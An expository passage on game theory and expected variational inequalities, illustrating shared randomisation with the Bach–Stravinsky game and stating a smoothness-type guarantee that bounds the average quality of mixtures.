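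In games, the players must also draw their actions jointly. If the two friends each toss their own coin, they meet only half the time. They need a shared signal, such as a public coin toss or an agreed calendar, and with it they can do better than in some equilibria. Zhang and colleagues use a game in which two players get 3 and 2 if both choose Bach, 2 and 3 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing otherwise. A shared coin toss gives each player 2.5 on average. In the only Nash equilibrium with equal payoffs, the players randomise separately and each gets 1.2 on average.

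Some guarantees about quality also carry over from equilibria to mixtures. Let W(x) measure how good decision x is, and let x° be the best decision. Suppose that constants λ > 0 and ν > −1 satisfy

⟨F(x), x° − x⟩ ≤ (1 + ν)W(x) − λW(x°) for every x in X.

If a mixture solves the expected variational inequality, the left-hand side averages at least −ε over the mixture, so the average quality is at least λ/(1 + ν) times the best, minus ε/(1 + ν). With λ = ν = 1, the average is at least half the best quality, minus ε/2. The condition extends one that Tim Roughgarden introduced for games. Without such a condition, a mixture can be as poor as any equilibrium. In the coin example with ε = 0.6, the operator is strongly monotone, so every nearly stable mixture concentrates around the worst model.
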